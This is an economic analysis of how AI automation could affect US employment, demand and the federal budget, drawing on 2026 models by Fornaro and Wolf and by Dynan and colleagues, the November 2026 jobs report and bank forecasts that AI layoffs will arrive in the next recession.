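Suppose there are seven firms, and AI can do a task for 30 dollars that costs 100 dollars in wages, so replacing a worker saves 70 dollars. The dismissed worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay, leaving a loss of 70 dollars, and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry loses 35 dollars of sales, but the firm that dismissed the worker bears only a seventh, or 5 dollars. The firm therefore gains 65 dollars, while the industry as a whole gains 35.

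Suppose also that the integration cost rises steadily from zero for the first task to 100 dollars for the last. Each firm then replaces 65 percent of its workers, stopping where the next replacement would cost more than 65 dollars to integrate. If the firms decided together, they would stop at 35 percent. The table uses the paper's formula to show how one firm's choice changes its profit, compared with no automation, for every 100 dollars of the original wage bill.

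| | The other six replace 35% | The other six replace 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm replaces 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| This firm replaces 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

The firm earns 4.5 dollars more by replacing 65 percent, whatever the others do. So all seven do it, and each gains 1.6 dollars, although each would have gained 6.1 dollars if they had all held back. Workers' total income falls to about 55 percent of its original level, compared with about 76 percent if the firms had cooperated.

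A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear all the lost sales itself, so in this model more competition means more layoffs. Better AI also makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more.

The result depends on how well displaced workers do afterwards. If they found new work at their old pay, there would be no lost spending and no externality. If they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely, citing research that displaced workers suffer large, lasting earnings losses. Changing their assumption about owners makes little difference in the example. If owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, firms would replace 61 percent of workers instead of 65.

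The model also measures everything in dollars, so it leaves out much of what customers gain from lower prices. It has no central bank or government deficit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability and do not say that a crisis has begun. They expect the problem to show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but 2026 has had high profits and few layoffs.

In the model, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive. In the example, the tax would be 30 dollars, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, supports spending but does not change what the firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on profits does not change the firm's choice either, since the more profitable option is still more profitable after tax. Retraining and severance pay help by reducing the income that displaced workers lose.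 An agreement among the firms to automate less would not last, because each would earn more by breaking it. To collect the tax on automated tasks, the government would have to decide what counts as one, and firms might move the work abroad.

Banerjee and Wang (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about expectations in *The Reverse Big Push*. They model service firms whose payrolls support one another's sales, and find that it can be stable either for all firms to keep their teams or for all to automate. Starting from the same workforce, firms automate if they expect demand to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. If this is right, a government could prevent layoffs by convincing firms that sales will keep growing. The model would also help explain why firms might put off cuts during a boom and then all make them at once.

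### The arithmetic of an AI slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the whole economy. Production requires a range of tasks. Capital (equipment and software) can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Advances in AI let capital do more of the tasks. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, who represent the richest tenth of households, own the capital and like to accumulate wealth, so they save much of their income.

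Let J be the share of tasks that capital does. In the model J is also capital's share of income, so workers receive the remaining 1 − J. If Y is output, C is what capitalists spend and I is investment, total spending is

Y = (1 − J)Y + C + I

Taking workers' spending to the other side gives JY = C + I, and therefore

Y = (C + I) / J

Suppose output is 100 and J is 0.40. Workers earn and spend 60, and capitalists' spending and investment make up the other 40. AI then raises J to 0.44, while C and I together remain at 40. If output stayed at 100, workers would receive only 56, so total spending would be 96 and firms could not sell everything. They cut production to 96, workers' income falls to about 54, and spending falls to about 94. The decline stops when output reaches 40 divided by 0.44, or 90.9, a fall of 9 percent. By then workers' income has dropped by 15 percent and capitalists' income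 is still 40.

Fornaro and Wolf show that C and I stay fixed if the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate where it was. Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages investment, but weaker sales lower that return by the same amount. In their numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, which implies a 7 percent fall in output, while the amount the economy could produce with everyone employed grows by up to 10 percent.

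Workers' share of income falls by about four points in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario for 2030, in which unemployment is only 4.6 percent, so a shift of that size is not an extreme assumption. Anthropic's economists left out falls in aggregate demand, and Fornaro and Wolf's arithmetic suggests how much that omission could matter if policymakers did nothing.

### Adding a government deficit

Fornaro and Wolf do not include a government deficit, but the equation is easy to extend as an illustration. If the government borrows an amount D from capitalists and spends it, and they do not cut their own spending, then

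Y = (C + I + D) / J

Multiplying both sides by J gives capital's income as C + I + D. This is the profits identity for an economy with no foreign trade and no saving by workers. The table uses the figures from the example.

| | J | C + I | Deficit | Output | Workers' income | Capital's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.40 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After AI, no response | 0.44 | 40 | 0 | 90.9 | 50.9 | 40 |
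| Deficit that restores the old output | 0.44 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| Deficit that raises output by 10 percent | 0.44 | 40 | 8.4 | 110 | 61.6 | 48.4 |

A deficit of 4 prevents the fall in output but not the rise in unemployment, because the economy can now produce 100 with fewer people. If it could produce 110 with everyone at work, Okun's law, a rule of thumb, gives about 5 percentage points of extra unemployment. The paper's own formula gives a much larger loss, about 16 percent of employment. After AI arrives, workers earn more than before only in the bottom row, where output reaches 110. Investment would probably rise along with output, so the deficit needed might be smaller than 8.4.

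The illustration makes deficits look more effective than they usually are. In it, each dollar of deficit raises output by about 2.30 dollars, because it assumes that workers spend all their income and interest rates stay the same. With the multiplier of 1 used earlier for the United States, preventing the 9 percent fall would take a deficit of about 9 percent of GDP instead of 4 percent.

Recent history loosely fits the equation. Profits' share of income rose after 2019 without a lasting slump, perhaps because deficits were large and households were spending their pandemic savings.

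### Would stimulus on the pandemic scale be enough?

The Reuters column argues that governments know how to deal with a shortage of spending. In the pandemic, Western governments provided stimulus worth more than 6 percent of GDP, and output and employment recovered quickly. Critics of Citrini add that stimulus should cause less inflation in an AI slump than it did in 2021, because AI would increase the supply of goods, which lockdowns had reduced.

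In the illustration, a stimulus worth 6 percent of output would more than restore the old level of output but not full employment. Such a stimulus might be harder to deliver than in 2020. The column notes that inflation since 2022 has turned voters and officials against large spending programmes, and that AI is a slower and vaguer threat than a virus. Unlike many people after the lockdowns, a clerk replaced by software also has no old job to return to.

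Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised a different doubt two days after the essay appeared. In her speech, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she considered a productivity boom in which growth stays strong while job losses raise unemployment. Central banks normally respond to unemployment by cutting interest rates, which works when firms have idle capacity because they lack customers. In Cook's scenario, firms have plenty of customers, and people are out of work because their skills no longer match the vacancies, so lower rates would mostly raise prices. Cook thinks education and workforce policies may be better suited to the problem.

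Cook's case is nearly the opposite of Citrini's, in which total spending collapses. Lower interest rates do little for unemployed insurance clerks when every electrician already has work, but they would put people back to work if electricians were unemployed too. The two cases should look different in the data, because a shortage of spending reduces vacancies in most industries and lowers inflation, whereas a mismatch between workers and jobs leaves many vacancies unfilled while unemployment rises.

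Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, said on the same day that Citrini had overstated AI's effect on employment. MishTalk quotes him as saying that AI is a tool that will not replace people.

### What Fornaro and Wolf's central bank can do

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank that aims for full employment can turn the slump into a boom. Output rises gradually by about 10 percent. At first the growth comes from investment in automation, and workers' consumption falls. Later, workers consume more than they did before AI, because output has grown enough to offset their smaller share of income.

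The first difficulty is inflation, which rises in the early years even though productivity is growing. When capital does more of the tasks, firms will employ everyone only if real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fall. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so this happens through higher prices. To keep inflation down, the central bank has to raise interest rates and accept unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf, like Cook, therefore expect a trade-off between jobs and inflation, but in their account it fades as firms install more equipment and each worker produces more.

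The second difficulty comes after the building slows. Until then, strong investment supports a high interest rate. Afterward, workers' smaller share of income leaves consumption weak, and full employment requires a lower rate than before AI. In one version of the model, government bonds initially pay about 0.5 percent after inflation, and the rate needed eventually falls below zero. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the central bank cannot cut rates that far. Output then stays below what the economy could produce, and firms invest less because sales are weak. Cook describes a similar path for the neutral rate of interest, the rate that keeps employment and inflation steady. AI investment may have raised it for now, and a shift of income to the well-off could lower it later.

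Fornaro and Wolf recommend adding an employment subsidy, in which the government pays part of firms' wage bills. The subsidy holds prices down by lowering the cost of labour, and supports spending by raising workers' income. A cut in taxes on labour would do the same. In the model, a tax on capitalists pays for the subsidy, so the deficit does not grow. The subsidy helps most when the economy is depressed. At full employment it raises consumption, so the central bank has to raise interest rates, which reduces investment.

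They say they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome. In their model, a slump requires the central bank to do nothing while unemployment rises, and the Federal Reserve would be unlikely to do that. They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery. If firms and investors expected faster growth as a result, they would spend more now, which might raise demand.

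### AI and the federal budget

A government can support spending for many years only if it can pay for it. In Citrini's scenario, federal revenue collapses because the United States mainly taxes what people earn. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect AI to improve the budget, even in a scenario with large and permanent job losses.

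They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years. They then add faster growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). They attach no probabilities to their four scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers lost | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
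|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

Most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly relative to the economy. In the first scenario, this accounts for 30 of the 39 points by which debt is lower, and higher revenue accounts for only 2. Social Security pensions, for example, rise with prices after people retire, not with wages. Dynan and colleagues suspect that some of this improvement is illusory. Congress has usually kept much of its spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, and it might not let pensioners and public services fall so far behind.

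Debt is lower in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but the same debt, because the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 percent of that income. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains, debt would be 94 points lower than projected rather than 49.

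Citrini was therefore right that a shift from wages to profits reduces revenue, but the direct effect is modest. If 4 percent of GDP moved from income taxed at 20.6 percent to income taxed at 15 percent, the government would lose about 0.2 percent of GDP, or 70 billion dollars a year. A 9 percent fall in output would cost about eight times as much at the average tax rate, so the danger to the budget comes mainly from the slump.

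Even the last scenario has far less unemployment than the executives forecast. Losing 6 percent of workers would leave about 10 million people without jobs, but Dynan and colleagues assume that two-thirds of them leave the labour force, so the unemployment rate rises by only 2 points over three decades.

They assume that people buy everything the economy can produce. They mention the risk that spending will fall short for years if income goes to people who save much of it, but do not pursue it. Such a shortfall could cancel out the improvement in the budget. Suppose the government had to borrow an extra 4 percent of GDP every year to keep demand up, as in the illustration above. If the interest rate equalled the economy's growth rate, 30 years of this would add 120 points to the ratio of debt to GDP. If the interest rate were 2 points lower than growth, it would add about 90. Both figures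 are much larger than the 49 points that the government gains.

Taxing savers and giving the money to people who will spend it would support demand without adding to government debt. The low tax rate on capital leaves room to raise it, and Dynan and colleagues list higher taxes on capital among the possible responses. But these taxes discourage investment, which also supports demand, and owners can move their capital abroad.

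Dynan and colleagues also consider help for displaced workers. Unemployment insurance already exists, and officials can pay it without deciding whether AI caused a layoff. It starts without a vote in Congress, which partly addresses the worry that governments would act too slowly. It generally replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks, but the average unemployed person in October 2026 had already been looking for 27 weeks. Longer benefits would support spending for longer, but research shows that people search harder for work as their benefits run out.

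Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job. A federal programme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid those over 50 half the difference for up to two years, and research found that it raised employment in the short run. The programme has been closed to people who lost their jobs after June 2022.

A universal basic income would do more to support spending but would cost far more. Paying every American 15,000 dollars a year would take more than 5 trillion dollars, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Dynan and colleagues also consider public jobs, such as caring for children and older people. In a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future with very few human jobs, 39 percent chose guaranteed public work, 31 percent chose a monthly payment and 24 percent were not sure.

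## October to December 2026: low unemployment and the forecast of layoffs in the next recession

The slump that economists modelled early in 2026 had not begun by December. US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025. Economists at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs still expect AI to displace many workers, but they think companies will make most of the cuts in the next recession. Low unemployment is not strong evidence against their forecast because employers are not hiring freely, and several of the things that kept unemployment low in 2026 could reverse in 2027.

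### The November jobs report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported on 4 December that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The BLS also cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs. AI is an unlikely cause of the November loss, because the biggest falls were not in office work. According to Rainey, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000. Health care gained 17,000 and manufacturing 13,000.

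Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that payrolls cannot grow much once nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long, chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak", and Gould also considers it weak in *A weakening labor market*.

The pay figures support the pessimists. Average hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 percent less than a year before. Employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer more. The figures on dismissals support Weinberg. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to 7 November, the lowest on record. Jobs are unusually secure, but people without one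 are finding it hard to get hired.

One month's job figure is weak evidence of a trend. The monthly change ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The economist Guy Berger prefers averages, and in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) he calculates that employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month over the past six months, while the unemployment rate fell by 0.27 percentage points.

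The unemployment rate fell in November almost entirely because people left the labour force. The household survey showed 22,000 more people in work and 178,000 fewer in the labour force, so the number of unemployed fell by 200,000. If those 178,000 had kept looking for work, the rate would have been 4.13 percent, compared with 4.14 percent in October.

### How few new jobs the country needs

Official figures put the labour force about 1 million below its level a year earlier. This is mostly the result of a statistical change, though much of the commentary took it as a real decline. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began to weight its household survey with new Census Bureau population estimates, which contain fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom do not. The BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in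 January 2026* (2026) shows that the change cut the measured labour force by 1.4 million in one month. The BLS did not revise the figures for 2025, so anyone who compares November 2026 with November 2025 counts the adjustment as a loss of workers.

The BLS also publishes a consistent series, explained in *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. On that series, Berger finds the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year, after growing by more than 1 million the year before. The series is approximate, because the BLS assumes that the mix of ages and sexes in its old estimates had been wrong by the same proportion since 2020. Berger also warns that new population estimates, due within weeks, could still show a small decline. The safest reading is that the labour force has almost stopped growing.

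Economists call the number of new jobs a month that keeps the unemployment rate steady the break-even rate. At 4 percent unemployment, 96 of every 100 people in the labour force have a job. If the labour force grows by 100 people, employers must add 96 jobs to hold the rate at 4 percent, and if it shrinks by 100 they can cut 96. In general,

break-even jobs = change in the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate)

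| Change in the labour force over a year | Change a month | Jobs a month that keep unemployment at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| +1 million (roughly the year before) | +83,000 | +80,000 |
| +337,000 (the consistent series) | +28,000 | +27,000 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| −1 million (the official comparison) | −83,000 | −80,000 |

Most other estimates of the break-even rate are lower than 27,000 jobs a month. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimate in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue* that the rate fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to 10,000 in July 2025 and an average of −3,000 from August to December 2025. They attribute most of the drop to unauthorised immigration, which surged from 2021 to 2024 and became a net outflow of 55,000 people a month by the second half of 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Friday’s jobs report is better than it looks*,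 researchers at the Federal Reserve Board put the rate below 10,000 and think that a healthy economy could occasionally lose 100,000 jobs in a month. Bank of America's estimate is 20,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* that Oxford Economics put the rate at 50,000 in August and expects it to be zero in 2027.

The fall in unemployment over the past six months fits the lower estimates of the break-even rate better. Job growth of 58,000 a month should have lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 points if the break-even rate was 27,000, and by about 0.2 points if it was −3,000. The survey recorded a fall of 0.27 points, but it is too noisy to show which estimate is right.

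If the country still needed 250,000 new jobs a month, unemployment would have risen by more than a percentage point a year with only 58,000. That calculation overstates the rise, because more immigration would also have meant more job growth. Cheremukhin and colleagues cite research finding that, in recent years, each additional immigrant worker added about one job to payrolls.

The weakest part of the break-even calculation is participation, the share of adults who are in the labour force. Cheremukhin and colleagues follow its recent trend without trying to explain it, and say it is hard to tell in real time how much of the decline reflects a weak economy. If participation had held steady, their break-even rate for late 2025 would have been about 30,000. If some people stopped looking for work because AI had removed the jobs they wanted, the method would conclude that the economy needed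 fewer new jobs.

There is no sign of this among people in their prime working years. Berger reports that 80.7 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in November, about the same as in mid-2023. But that measure leaves out everyone under 25, and the Stanford payroll study found its large gap among workers aged 22 to 25.

Berger and the pessimists also disagree about the long-term unemployed. In November, 28 percent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger calls this a false signal because the share rose when many people with short spells of unemployment found work or stopped looking. Berger's arithmetic is right, but the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more has hardly changed in a year of falling unemployment, as one would expect if employers rarely lay people off and rarely hire. A worker displaced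 in such a market could wait a long time for a new job.

### Data centres, share prices and the jobs AI creates

Companies are hiring many people to build the data centres that AI runs on. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in construction. The estimate was 212,000 in June. If the increase since then reflects new jobs and not a revision, it averages about 18,000 jobs a month, nearly a third of all job growth in the past six months.

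These jobs depend on how much companies build each year, so they can disappear even if every existing data centre stays open. An electrician who finishes wiring one data centre needs another to wire. If companies build 60 data centres next year instead of 100, about four in ten of the jobs will disappear. If all 319,000 jobs disappeared and everyone who held them looked for work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

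The equipment inside the buildings adds more to total spending. Goldman puts US investment in AI hardware at 697 billion dollars a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Much of the equipment comes from abroad and supports jobs there. Growth can slow even if investment does not fall. If companies spend 700 billion dollars more this year than last year and keep spending at that level next year, the spending adds to growth this year but not next year.

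Rising share prices, which enthusiasm for AI has helped to push up, support employment less directly. A couple whose retirement savings have grown may go ahead with a new kitchen, and economists call this extra spending the wealth effect. Its size is uncertain, but as a rough guide, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that households with savings spend two cents more for each extra dollar of wealth. At that rate, a rise of 10 trillion dollars in the value of shares would add about 200 billion a year to spending, or 0.6 percent of GDP. By Okun's law, that would lower unemployment by about 0.3 points, and an equal fall in share prices would raise it by as much. Share prices can fall that far in a few months, whereas building projects take longer to wind down.

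The most optimistic estimate is The Economist's, as reported in *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026). In September, The Economist calculated that AI had created about 1 million US jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI. It estimated the million from employment trends in AI-related occupations and in infrastructure, and cautioned that not all of those jobs were due to AI. The layoff count also leaves out attrition, so the ratio of five jobs created for each one lost is too high.

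One million jobs in a little over three years is about 26,000 a month, but Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 a month. Both figures can be roughly right, because Goldman's covers the industries where AI affects the work, while The Economist included the people building the infrastructure. The Economist's million probably includes some of the 319,000 construction jobs, so the two figures should not be added together. Some of the other jobs may also be temporary. A consultant who connects an insurer's claims records to an AI system has work while the insurer is reorganising, and the insurer may need fewer clerks afterwards.

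### The forecast that layoffs are waiting

The view that AI layoffs will come in the next recession has circulated among bank economists since August 2025. That month, Murat Tasci of JPMorgan warned that the next recession could displace large numbers of people in non-routine mental work, the jobs of scientists, engineers, designers and lawyers. Ma (2025), in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*, describes the reasoning. Routine jobs have taken longer to recover after each recession, while professional jobs barely fell in past recessions and usually led the recovery. Professional jobs have also grown from 30 percent of employment in the early 1980s to nearly 45 percent. If AI made them follow the same pattern as routine jobs, the economy would lose the group that usually led its recoveries. Forty-five percent of today's workforce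 is about 74 million people, and if one in twenty of them lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by 2.2 percentage points.

Tasci found it "ominous" that, for the first time, people who had last worked in professional jobs made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from non-routine manual work such as food preparation and personal care. I find this less ominous. The professional group is much larger and growing, so it was bound to overtake the manual group eventually unless its unemployment rate kept falling. Even in October 2026, professional workers were less than half as likely to be unemployed as service workers.

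In October 2025 David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman Sachs reached a similar view by different reasoning. They expected output to grow well while employment grew slowly, and called this "jobless growth". They wrote that the full effect of AI on workers might not become visible until a recession, because companies use recessions to lay off people in their less productive areas. They did not forecast mass unemployment, and were sceptical of the boldest claims about it.

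Their colleague Joseph Briggs quantified the idea in a note of 22 October 2026, reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent, and he expects the transition to displace up to 9 percent of workers, about 15 million people. He expects slower hiring to reduce employment by a further 3 percent. In August 2025 he had estimated that the same productivity gain would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent.

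Displacing 9 percent of workers is less drastic than it sounds if they are re-employed. If the other 91 percent each produced 15 percent more, total output would rise by about 5 percent even if none of the displaced workers found new jobs. The economy gets the rest of the 15 percent only when displaced workers find jobs about as productive as the ones they lost.

Briggs found, as Jaimovich and Siu had, that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in expansions and dropped in recessions. He also compared industries and found that a productivity gain from new technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when the national unemployment rate was rising. That is 170,000 to 340,000 people in today's labour force. This supports his view that recessions make displacement worse, but the effect is far smaller than mass unemployment.

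The largest effect was in 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted. Employment in them fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate. A recession that raised unemployment from 4 to 7 percent would therefore remove an extra 12 percent of the jobs in such an occupation. In an occupation of 1 million people, that is 120,000 jobs on top of those that technology would have removed in a healthy economy. Nationally, the recession would put about 5 million people out of work, or 3 percent of everyone employed, so the disrupted occupation's extra loss would be about four times the national rate.

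Briggs chose the 25 occupations because technology had disrupted them, so that result shows when their losses came but not how likely a given occupation is to be disrupted. The effect would probably be weaker in a list of occupations that people once expected computers to eliminate, including those that survived.

### Goldman's outlook for 2027

On 15 November Goldman published its forecast for the US economy in 2027. Its economists noted that 2026 had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but that layoffs had stayed historically low. They expect little hiring and little firing for one more year, before AI displacement has a larger effect "in subsequent years". They forecast growth of 2.4 percent, above the consensus, and no recession.

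This outlook is hard to reconcile with Briggs's note. If layoffs wait for a recession, and Goldman does not foresee one, Goldman has no obvious reason to expect them in 2028 rather than 2032. The date makes more sense if Goldman is making a different forecast, that better software and wider adoption will eventually displace workers in good times as well, and a recession would only speed this up. A sharp rise in layoffs of office staff in 2028, while the economy is healthy, would confirm the outlook and count against the view that companies wait for a recession.

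### Managers who keep staff anyway

Some sceptics think the mass layoffs will never come. In an essay of 9 November the political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why a middle manager might keep people whose reports and spreadsheets AI could produce. The manager may like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, need allies in office politics, or not want to feel like a bad person. These reasons have little to do with how much the staff produce. Hanania concludes that such behaviour limits how efficient an economy can become.

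Hanania's argument is a good explanation of why layoffs are low now, but it is less convincing as a forecast because several of his reasons weaken in a recession. A manager who feels guilty about dismissing a loyal assistant can blame head office in a bad year, and head office stops tolerating large teams when profits fall. His reasons may explain why firms keep surplus staff until the slump that Briggs expects. New firms also weaken his argument, because a start-up that never hired assistants has no loyalty to them and can undercut older firms.

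Hanania also cites world economic growth, which averaged 3.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 2.9 percent from 2023 to 2025, as a sign that AI has not transformed anything. Those figures stop before the most capable AI agents came into use, and the US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026.

Arvind Narayanan's objection is about the work itself, not office politics. He compares a job to a sandwich, with the core task as the meat and the checking and supervision around it as the bun. He argues that AI reduces the core task but increases the checking and supervision. If he is right, firms would still need their staff in a recession, and those that dismissed them would see mistakes accumulate and have to rehire when sales recovered. Briggs, by contrast, expects the jobs lost in the next recession not to come back.

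The BLS projects that employment of software developers will grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to SmarterArticles. But the BLS assumes an economy close to full employment when it makes these projections, so they don't indicate what would happen in a recession.

### How good is the forecast?

The forecast is based on what happened to routine jobs in past recessions. Tasci's figures show that those recessions affected professional jobs least, so he is predicting a break with their history. That may be justified, because AI can do a good deal of professional work and earlier software could not. But the evidence from clerks and machine operators applies to professional jobs only by analogy. Hershbein and Kahn's evidence on office jobs points to a milder outcome.

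There have also been few recessions to learn from. According to Lichtenberg, Briggs counts drops in routine work in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Two of these are poor examples of lasting job losses. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine jobs came back after the 1982 recession, and total employment recovered unusually fast after 2020. The 25 occupations add less evidence than they seem to, since they all went through the same national recessions.

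AI's rapid improvement could shorten the delay. Suppose a firm would save 25 million dollars by reorganising in a slump instead of a boom, and the technology would save it 2 million in the first year. If the annual saving stayed the same, the savings lost by waiting would take twelve and a half years to reach 25 million. If it doubled every year, they would pass 25 million before the end of the fourth year, so a firm that expected a longer wait would do better to reorganise during the boom. AI may also lower the cost of reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects a company's old systems.

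Rapid improvement in AI can also lengthen the delay. An insurer that redesigns its claims department around this year's AI may have to do so again in eighteen months, so a cautious manager might prefer to wait and disrupt the staff once. I expect the growing savings to outweigh this caution eventually, because a manager who always waits for the next model never saves anything, but that could still take several years.

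A harder problem is that almost no evidence from a boom can refute the forecast. If layoffs stay low in 2027 or 2028, its supporters can say that the recession has not come yet. Goldman's outlook already allows for one more quiet year. A forecast that only a recession can test still has some value, but low layoffs during a boom are not evidence for it.

Economists could test the forecast without a national recession by comparing, for example, insurers that are losing customers with insurers that are gaining them. If slumps trigger automation, the shrinking insurers should cut claims clerks by much more than the drop in their business explains, and should not rehire when customers return. If they cut clerks and field inspectors in equal proportion, that would be evidence against the forecast. When a recession comes, employment in the exposed occupations should fall more than it did in 2009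 if the forecast is right, and should still be below its pre-recession level two or three years after output recovers.

### What could end the delay in 2027

Higher interest rates are the most immediate risk. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates despite the weak jobs report. The labour force is hardly growing, which holds unemployment down but also strengthens the case for higher rates, because 4.0 percent unemployment suggests that the economy has few spare workers. Inflation is also well above the 2 percent target. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Berger expects unemployment to keep falling in early 2027 but thinks tighter monetary policy may slow or reverse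 the improvement later in the year.

Higher rates would weaken the other supports as well, because they tend to lower share prices and slow the building of data centres.

A fall in AI investment could also start within the industry, if customers pay less for AI than the builders of data centres expect. The effect on layoffs would be mixed. Firms could automate less with disappointing AI, but the owners of data centres already built would have to cut prices to fill them, so a firm whose sales had just fallen could rent capable software more cheaply than before.

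The federal budget is the remaining support. The Congressional Budget Office expects the boost from the 2025 tax law to fade in 2027 and 2028, and rising interest costs may push Congress to cut spending. The table gives rough, illustrative sizes for each of these changes, not forecasts. I used Okun's law and a multiplier of 1, and assumed that a third of AI hardware comes from abroad.

| Change | Lost demand, percent of GDP | Rise in unemployment, points |
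|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction returns to its old trend (319,000 jobs) | not needed | 0.2 |
| AI hardware investment falls halfway back to its 2022 level | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Shares lose 10 trillion dollars of value | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The federal deficit shrinks by 1 percent of GDP | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All four together | | 1.4 |

None of these alone would cause a severe recession. Together they would raise unemployment to about 5.4 percent, and by Briggs's estimate occupations that AI is disrupting would lose an extra 5 or 6 percent of their jobs over five years. They are quite likely to happen together, since a collapse in AI investment would bring down share prices, and higher interest rates could cause both. The Federal Reserve would normally cut rates in such a slump, but with inflation at 3.7 percent that would be harder than it was in 2008 or 2020.
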